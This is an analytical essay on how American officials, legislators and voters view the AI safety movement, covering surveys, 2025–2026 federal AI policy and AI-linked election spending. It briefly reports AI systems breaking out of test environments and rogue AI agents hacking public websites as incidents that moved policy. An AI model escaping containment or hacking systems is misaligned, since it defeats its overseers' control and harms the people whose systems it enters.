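Each side can accuse the other of helping China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has urged stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, while Sacks was a prominent supporter of looser ones. The goal of staying ahead of China therefore does not by itself explain the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

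Albergotti, a technology editor with long experience of corporate spin, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincere but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. Even if both are right, Anthropic might still profit from regulation.

Premise 4 requires that elites distrust the movement because of their position. Sacks and Krishnan came to the White House from venture capital, where opposition to AI regulation was already common. They may have distrusted the movement before they took office, in which case their distrust is better evidence about technology investors than about policymakers.

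### What national security practitioners say anonymously

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is the most detailed recent survey of people who make or advise on policy. It covered 111 national security practitioners, who were promised confidentiality, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and about 16 had worked in or for Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which is part of the AI safety movement, funded the project.

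The result that got the most attention was that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. This figure combines their answers to two questions. Respondents chose a range of probabilities for how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and did the same for how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI.

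Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Among them, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for the risk. The 61% figure combines the first two groups, which make up about 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample.

Counting people who chose the same range for both questions is questionable because the ranges are wide. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% and would accept 4% finds the risk acceptable, but could choose "one percent to under five percent" both times. Only the 45%, less than a majority, clearly find the risk too high, although a heading in the survey report says that "most" do. People can also find the risk too high while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, and 35% of respondents set their limit below 1%.

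The survey's other headline number also needs correcting. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that 93% of the 42 people who took the cybersecurity section favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks. In the full results, 93% chose some form of regulatory standard:

- 36% chose federal baselines combined with rules for each sector.
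- 31% chose standards for each sector.
- 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

Some people who chose the other two options probably also wanted binding rules, but only the 26%, about 11 people, chose an option described as mandatory. Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate beyond human control within ten years, which the press release also misreports as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%, so they agreed very little.

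Even with these corrections, the practitioners took the risks of AI seriously. The median respondent gave loss of control a one-in-three chance. 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed them. Only 10% wanted the country to prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, the kind the movement worries about most.

When the practitioners had to place themselves between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. In Gallup's 2025 poll, the public preferred safety rules to the fastest possible development by 80% to 9%. The results aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and Gallup didn't offer "balanced" as an answer, but even the practitioners who picked a side were almost evenly divided. Officials may really favor safety less than the public does,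 as the claim about elites predicts, but that would be a difference in policy preferences, not in trust.

Practitioners' free-text comments are the survey's closest thing to a measure of trust, and much of the suspicion in them is directed at AI companies. Several practitioners worried that the government lacks the expertise to check what companies tell it, and one warned that this could let companies shape policy for profit. This is Sacks's fear of regulatory capture applied to the whole industry. Another respondent thought leaders had "focused too much on the risk" at the expense of innovation, which is a criticism of their priorities rather than their honesty.

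The sample probably makes policymakers look more worried than they are. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 per completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already cared about AI risk. That could partly explain the high estimates of loss of control, but it makes the even split on speed and safety more striking. But the survey closed before companies disclosed in July and August that their AI systems had broken out of test environments, news that might have raised concern.

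The survey also doesn't show that policymakers say one thing in public and another in private. According to the press release, a consensus among anonymous respondents has not become a public call for regulation. But Vance, Sacks and Krishnan aren't known to be among the 111 respondents, so the contrast may be between different people. To show that officials' public and private views differ, researchers would have to compare the same officials' speeches with their anonymous answers.

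### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey covers many more officials, though they have less influence over AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
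|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points in a year. The agree/disagree format probably inflated support in both waves, but it can't easily explain the increase. A change in the mix of parties can't explain it either, since support rose in both parties. Something that year must have changed officials' minds, most likely ChatGPT.

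Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but differed more about what the government should do. So much of the Republican opposition to regulation came from people who expected the same harms as Democrats did. They may have disliked regulation in general, which doesn't imply that they distrusted people who warn about AI.

The local officials' answers are mainly of historical interest. They date from years before the disputes of 2025 and 2026, and many of the officials had probably never heard of an organised AI safety movement. 52% said they weren't well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they were. Their answers do show that officials' views on AI can change quickly when the technology does.

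### Members of Congress on the record

Congress is harder to survey, so an informal analysis in January 2026 relied on members' public statements about AI. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's statements and another, GPT-4o, to score them from 0 to 100 on measures such as how much concern they showed about a risk to humanity.

The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. They came from both parties, but the members most concerned about human extinction were mostly Democrats. Many members talked about China, and some conservatives cited it as the only reason for their position. Three of the most safety-minded members had some technical training: Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a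 computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's in machine learning.

The scores are rough because they depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of politicians' remarks, and the analyst checked only some of them. The analysis also measured concern about AI, not attitudes to campaigners. The silence of the 151 members doesn't show hostility, since they may have had no opinion or no reason to share one. So few members had publicly engaged with the movement's main worry that widespread hostility toward it in Congress is less likely.

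By April 2026, some House members were openly anxious about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news story on a participant's website, describes an on-the-record House roundtable where Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

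Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, told the same roundtable that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but he also wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research". Like the actuary in the earlier example, he supported a precaution even though he rejected the forecast.

Anonymous surveys of congressional staff can help too, though the Punchbowl News survey covered which issues senior aides thought would matter to voters, not the aides' own views of the movement. Adding a question about how much aides trust AI safety organisations, AI companies and universities would provide much better evidence on premise 3.

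### From blocking state laws to reviewing new models

In 2025 federal AI policy was mainly about removing rules. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing new models. Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. The Senate struck the measure from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the agreement among senators, because the measure's sponsors had given up on it by then. Some opponents cared most about child safety or the power of states, so a vote against the measure didn't necessarily show support for the AI safety movement.

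The administration kept trying to block state AI laws in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In spring 2026, according to Platformer, officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills.

The first clear change came with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the government considered it a national security risk. Officials who had mocked the Biden policy began to discuss reviewing models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to a Commerce Department centre called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration removed "safety" from its name. The Platformer columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of Trump's officials. The reporting is better evidence of a change in policy than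 of officials joining the movement, because an official can fear a hacking tool without sharing the movement's other beliefs.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October argued that the result was in practice a licensing system, which the order had explicitly rejected.

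On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits, protections against AI entering systems without permission, and a planned ten-person board to oversee safety. The companies would otherwise largely regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In early December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

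By 4 December, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals, Transformer reported: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a reversal from 2025, when the main proposal in Congress was to stop states from acting at all. But none has become law, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

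### Trust, incidents or votes

These changes brought policy closer to what the movement wants, but officials can adopt a group's proposals without trusting the group. They may have been reacting to AI incidents or worrying about the midterm elections.

The White House is a counterexample to the idea behind premise 2, since it adopted some safety measures while openly distrusting the people who had campaigned for them. Trump called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" 15 days before signing the accord. By then, his administration had accepted early access to models and was about to endorse independent audits, both of which safety advocates support.

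Incidents are a better explanation, because officials often cited them as their reason and the timing fits. The administration returned to reviewing models after Mythos, not after a campaign or a report. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI systems. They wrote in a letter that rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

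However, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced that bill a year earlier, so the incidents can't have been their original motive, though they gave existing supporters a stronger argument. The incidents did not persuade other politicians, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson. He said that AI was serious but opposed a moratorium because, he said, America would lose its edge over China. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that he told AI companies they could slow down without the government making them. Johnson opposes the rules without accusing anyone of bad faith, which puts him closer to the owner of the small software firm than to Sacks.

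Congress also offers some evidence of trust, at least in people who work on AI. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. This was a striking change for Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to block state AI laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motivation. The resignation was a warning rather than an incident, so the senators can only have acted on it if they found it credible.

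But Coxon's credibility doesn't automatically extend to the wider movement. Campaigners may be paid to warn people and may never have worked on the models, unlike a researcher who knows the company from the inside and gives up a job there to issue a warning. Over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had also warned in an open letter that AI development could outrun our ability to control it. A legislator could believe all these insiders and still be suspicious of groups that lobby with donors' money.

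The election gave politicians another reason to act. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which most voters said neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Because the accord signed five weeks before the vote was voluntary, it let Trump show concern without giving up much.

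The House, though, did not vote on any AI legislation before leaving for a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. If politicians had feared losing support over AI, it would probably have held a vote first. Members may have thought that few voters would choose a candidate based on this issue, as senior staff had predicted in April. Lawmakers were still promoting AI bills in December, after the election, so electoral caution can't have been their only motive. But proposing a bill takes little effort, and a vote on one would be much better evidence of what Congress wants.

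Incidents therefore seem to explain most of the change, and electoral caution may explain why the accord was voluntary. The evidence that members of Congress came to trust the AI safety movement is weak, and there is almost none that the White House did.

### The British comparison

Campaigners have had a friendlier reception in Britain. ControlAI has briefed members of both houses of Parliament on the danger of losing control of AI, and The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Publicly backing a named group's campaign is better evidence of trust than telling a pollster that AI needs regulation, because a politician who backs the group will share its embarrassment if it turns out to be dishonest. But the supporters make up well under a tenth of the two houses, and we don't know how many other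 members were briefed and not convinced.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Safety campaigners make similar arguments. Burnham's office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents.

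Burnham has not yet followed this with a law. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but he has indicated that international principles should come first. The American president calls the danger a hoax, yet his government has already made a company withdraw its most advanced models. Officials' comments on the movement's concerns do not reliably show how strictly they regulate AI.

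## What happens when elites try to move voters

Few Americans have an opinion of the AI safety movement, but people with money and influence have begun trying to shape what the public thinks of it. If voters adopt the views of leaders they trust, a gap between elite and public opinion might not last long.

### When leaders disagree in public

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or commentator that people use to form an opinion on an issue they know little about. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, sets out the best-known theory of how these cues work. Zaller argued that on most issues people have no fixed opinion and answer pollsters with whatever considerations come to mind, many of them picked up from leaders in the news. The public tends to go along with leaders when they agree, but once the parties' leaders disagree,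 people follow the side they trust and opinion divides by party.

A message changes a person's mind only if the person both hears it and accepts it, so the chance of a change is the chance of hearing it times the chance of accepting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the president attacks AI safety groups. A Republican who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing the attack and, with no reason to doubt it, a 90% chance of accepting it, so the chance of a change is 9%. A Republican who follows the news has a 90% chance of hearing it and an 80% chance of accepting it, so the chance is 72%. A Democrat who follows the news also has a 90% chance of hearing it but only a 5% chance of accepting it, so the chance is 4.5%. The attack would turn most attentive Republicans against the groups and change few other minds. Elite cues therefore have the most effect on people who know little about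 the issue but enough about politics to notice who is on which side.

On this theory, the public's lack of hostility to the AI safety movement is fragile. If the movement became famous and one party's leaders kept attacking it, that party's voters would probably come to distrust it too, and distrust would no longer be mainly an elite phenomenon.

Something similar happened to social media moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how Republican politicians framed it as biased and a threat to free speech, and how it became highly politicised. By contrast, *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad early support for AI regulation in both parties, even for the more controversial kinds. It attributes this partly to AI being a new issue without established party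 cues.

Those cues now exist, and voters show some signs of dividing by party. Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap may not have grown by that much, but the Rutgers surveys also show Republicans and Democrats diverging on whether AI will act in the public interest.

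Opinion on regulation has been more stable. By May 2026, White House officials had been criticising AI regulation for more than a year. That month, Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and later became lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

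In the academic survey reported by the Cobb County Courier, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, but party had no significant effect once the pollsters controlled for other traits, including ideology. That result probably understates the difference between the parties. Most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference.

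### What experiments on cues and messages show

Experiments can separate the effect of a cue from everything else that happened in the same months, which polls can't do. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments that randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support was significantly lower among people who read that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. Those people were also more likely to look for more information, so some people treat cues as a warning to check rather than simply as orders.

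Trade is a much older political issue than AI, so people may have had firmer opinions about it. If so, cues from elites would shift opinions about AI rules more easily. But outside an experiment, cues have to reach voters first, and many voters pay little attention to AI policy.

The closest result on AI rules is that Democrats' support for SB 1047 dropped 18 points when the AI Policy Institute and Ball named the people on each side. Cue theory predicts a drop, because the critics included prominent Democrats. However, the same respondents had already answered the question without names, and Elon Musk's name among the supporters may have turned as many Democrats against the bill as Nancy Pelosi's name among the critics.

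Messages that don't mention politicians can also shift support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The study tested framing rather than elite cues, but it suggests that a short message can change some of the support for AI rules.

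People seem harder to move when they hear both sides. The University of Maryland (2025) reported that majorities in both parties favoured all five domestic proposals in its survey that summer, although the White House had recently published a plan opposing AI regulation. Similarly, in the SB 1047 polls, support fell sharply when the description was one-sided and recovered when it was balanced.

A better experiment would describe a law requiring safety tests and randomly divide respondents into three groups. One group would be told that Trump opposes the law, another that AI safety groups wrote it, and the third nothing about who supports or opposes it. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 4 points. Asking respondents afterwards whether they trust AI safety groups would show whether hearing that Trump opposes the law also lowers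 trust in the people who campaign for it.

### Whether donors manufactured the fear

David Sacks believes that elites have already moved the public in the other direction, toward distrust of AI. In November 2025 he argued that Americans' distrust wasn't organic and that a network of billionaires linked to effective altruism had paid for it. If he is right, that distrust is weak evidence of what people would think without that influence.

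If the claim is right, fear should have grown as donors spent more, the donors' message should have reached the people who are afraid, and those people should fear the same things the donors do.

The timing fits only partly. The jump in concern that Pew measured in 2023 followed both the release of ChatGPT and the movement's most successful publicity, the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Either ChatGPT or the publicity could explain the jump. But the donors kept spending afterwards, while concern stayed level in Pew's surveys and fell in Gallup's until 2025, the year Sacks made his claim.

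Search data support the same conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the letter, the statement and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. People can absorb a message without searching for it, but if a billion-dollar campaign had terrified a country, searches should have risen more.

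Only about 1% of Americans know what effective altruism is, but the movement could still have influenced the public, because propaganda can work on people who don't know who paid for it. A better test is whether people have come across the message. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the mechanism Sacks has in mind is real, though the headlines they used had only a small effect.

What people worry about is the biggest problem for his claim. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, and that these fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Trippenbach and colleagues tested this more directly by showing 1,063 people messages about different AI risks. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

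That paper's lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is a case for mobilising the public on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral source. But its result is unwelcome to campaigners who have spent years warning about extinction, and it is dated the same day as Roytburg's article on Sacks's claim, so it was hardly written to rebut him. A more serious limit is that a message can fail to mobilise people who already believe it. In various polls cited in the paper, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held steady.

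Sacks's evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries also differ in press freedom, economic growth and the kinds of AI people use, so the comparison can't isolate the donors' effect on opinion. Doubts about AI are also common in other rich democracies. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

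A modest version of the claim is plausible. The movement is surely one reason pollsters ask about extinction from AI, and it has probably made the idea more familiar, although films such as *The Terminator* did so earlier. But the movement's influence can't easily explain why so many people worry about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills.

This test will become harder to apply. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those worries could create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. If the movement takes that advice, a future poll showing more fear about jobs might partly reflect its spending, and nobody could tell just from what people fear.

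### A Manhattan primary

The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district seemed to test whether money could move voters on AI safety. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), made him its main target. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, and its donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, supported Bores.

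Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Reports agree on how much Leading the Future spent but not on how much Bores's supporters spent. Newsday (2026) published its figures before the vote, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave different ones just after it, and Stan (2026) looked back in November in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

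| Source | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Newsday | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | $7.6 million |
| NOTUS | About $13 million from Public First | About $8 million |
| Rogelberg | $19 million from all safety groups | $8 million |
| Stan | About $15 million from Public First | Over $8.1 million |

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the sources count different donors. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, made the pledge. Adding his $3.5 million to Stan's figure for Public First gives $18.5 million, close to Rogelberg's total for all the safety groups. Bores's side therefore lost despite spending more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

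This was not clearly a defeat for AI safety, because Lasher had other advantages. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, bringing outside spending to about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against Bores or for Lasher. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and was the favourite to win.

The result is even weaker evidence about AI policy because the two leading candidates largely agreed on it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports. A voter who wanted strict AI rules could have been happy with either man. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way.

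The campaign's personal attacks are more relevant to trust. Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to buy Bores a seat, and his opponents repeated the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, who came third, told him he was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks had voiced much the same suspicion, but this time the audience was Democratic voters, who mostly dislike Trump's White House. Carson replied that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. On those figures Anthropic supplied about 40% of the money, which is less than his critics implied but still a large share for one company.

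Voters may have believed the charge, ignored it or disliked Bores for another reason. He had worked for Palantir, a technology company, and said he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. That history was awkward in one of the most Democratic districts in the country, and anyone who voted against him because of it was reacting more to immigration policy than to AI.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The timing is suggestive, but the attacks also brought in the $19 million that helped Bores, so supportive advertising could have moved voters as much as resentment of the industry did. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either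 of you".

### Utah, South Carolina and a Democratic landslide

AI-related super PACs had spent about $50 million by late June, roughly half of it in New York, so New York got more attention than other races that were at least as informative.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his June primary for a state Senate seat after campaigning against AI money in politics. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. His win doesn't fit the simplest version of cue theory, which predicts that Republican voters would side with their president's staff, but many of them may never have heard about the dispute and so had no cue to follow. In another Utah primary, Karianne Lisonbee made a proposed AI data center her issue and attacked Representative Blake Moore, who had not directly opposed it. She lost.

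Stan reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

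Some supporters of AI safety claimed this as a victory. But the Democrats won heavily and were on course for as many as 261 House seats, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. Party is a simpler explanation for these losses than AI, because the Republicans backed by safety groups should have done better if voters had been rewarding candidates for favouring AI safety.

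Success rates are also a poor measure of influence, because a super PAC can choose races it is sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. The same doubt applies to Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI and data center regulation and won all six of its races. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) mention that record in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Although the Center has an interest in taking credit, they say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

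Votes on data centers are better evidence of opinion because the ballot questions didn't involve a candidate's party. Voters opposed AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though these measures were about local construction, not safety rules for the most capable models.

Changing votes may not have been the main purpose of the spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to think that writing an AI law without the industry would make them a target, and Public First wanted them to expect help. Such a signal can work even if no voter notices it. Hashim thinks the industry's losses will make members of Congress less afraid, and he expects a stronger AI bill early in 2027.

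### What politicians think voters want

Politicians who fear voters' reaction to an AI law have to guess what it would be, and politicians often misjudge public opinion on other subjects. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) draws on surveys that asked 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. In an early version of the research, described in *Washington Monthly*, the average error was more than 20 percentage points among conservative politicians and several points among liberal ones.

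An error of that size could decide a vote on AI. Suppose 60% of a district wants mandatory safety tests, and its conservative congresswoman underestimates that support by 20 points. She would believe 40% wanted the tests and might vote against them, thinking she was representing her district. Politicians tend to hear from people who write, call or donate, and trade associations call more often than voters who rank AI fifteenth among the issues they care about.

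These surveys predate the politics of AI, and the error may not carry over. Regulation in general is a liberal cause, but many Republicans who dislike it make an exception for AI. Elites' tendency to believe that the public agrees with them might matter more. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher describes this "false consensus effect" as large and persistent. The study found less evidence that elites consistently think the public is more conservative than it is.

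The two errors can have opposite results. A Democratic senator who wants strict AI rules would underestimate how many voters agree with her if she made the error Broockman and Skovron found, and she might hesitate. If she instead assumed that voters share her opinions, she would overestimate their support and perhaps promise more than they want, such as a long pause in AI development. Either error would lead a Republican who opposes AI rules to think that voters oppose them too.

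Campaigners can make this mistake too. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people in the AI safety community took up the cause because of early warnings of mortal danger and find it hard to believe that others won't react the same way. The researchers' message tests suggest that most people don't react that way to such warnings.

Campaign spending gives some indication of what politicians think about AI and voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public guidance for outside advertisers in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent advertising money on, ahead of crime. Yet in a national New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

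Campaign staff may have overestimated the issue's importance, but there are good reasons to advertise on a subject that few people rank first. Most of these advertisements tied AI to worries that voters do rank highly, such as electricity bills and tax breaks for data center developers. Carson also argues that a small group of voters who care intensely can help a candidate more than a large indifferent one. These reasons make it harder to explain a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, the kind of message that had performed worst in the 2025 tests. Either the campaign misjudged its audience or the AI incidents of 2026 had made people more willing to listen.

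Advertising can't show what politicians believe about public opinion of the AI safety movement. Researchers could ask members of Congress what share of their constituents have heard of effective altruism and what share distrust it, then compare those estimates with a poll of the constituents. A congressman whose staff argue about effective altruists every week might guess that a third of his district has heard of them, when the real figure is probably closer to 1%.
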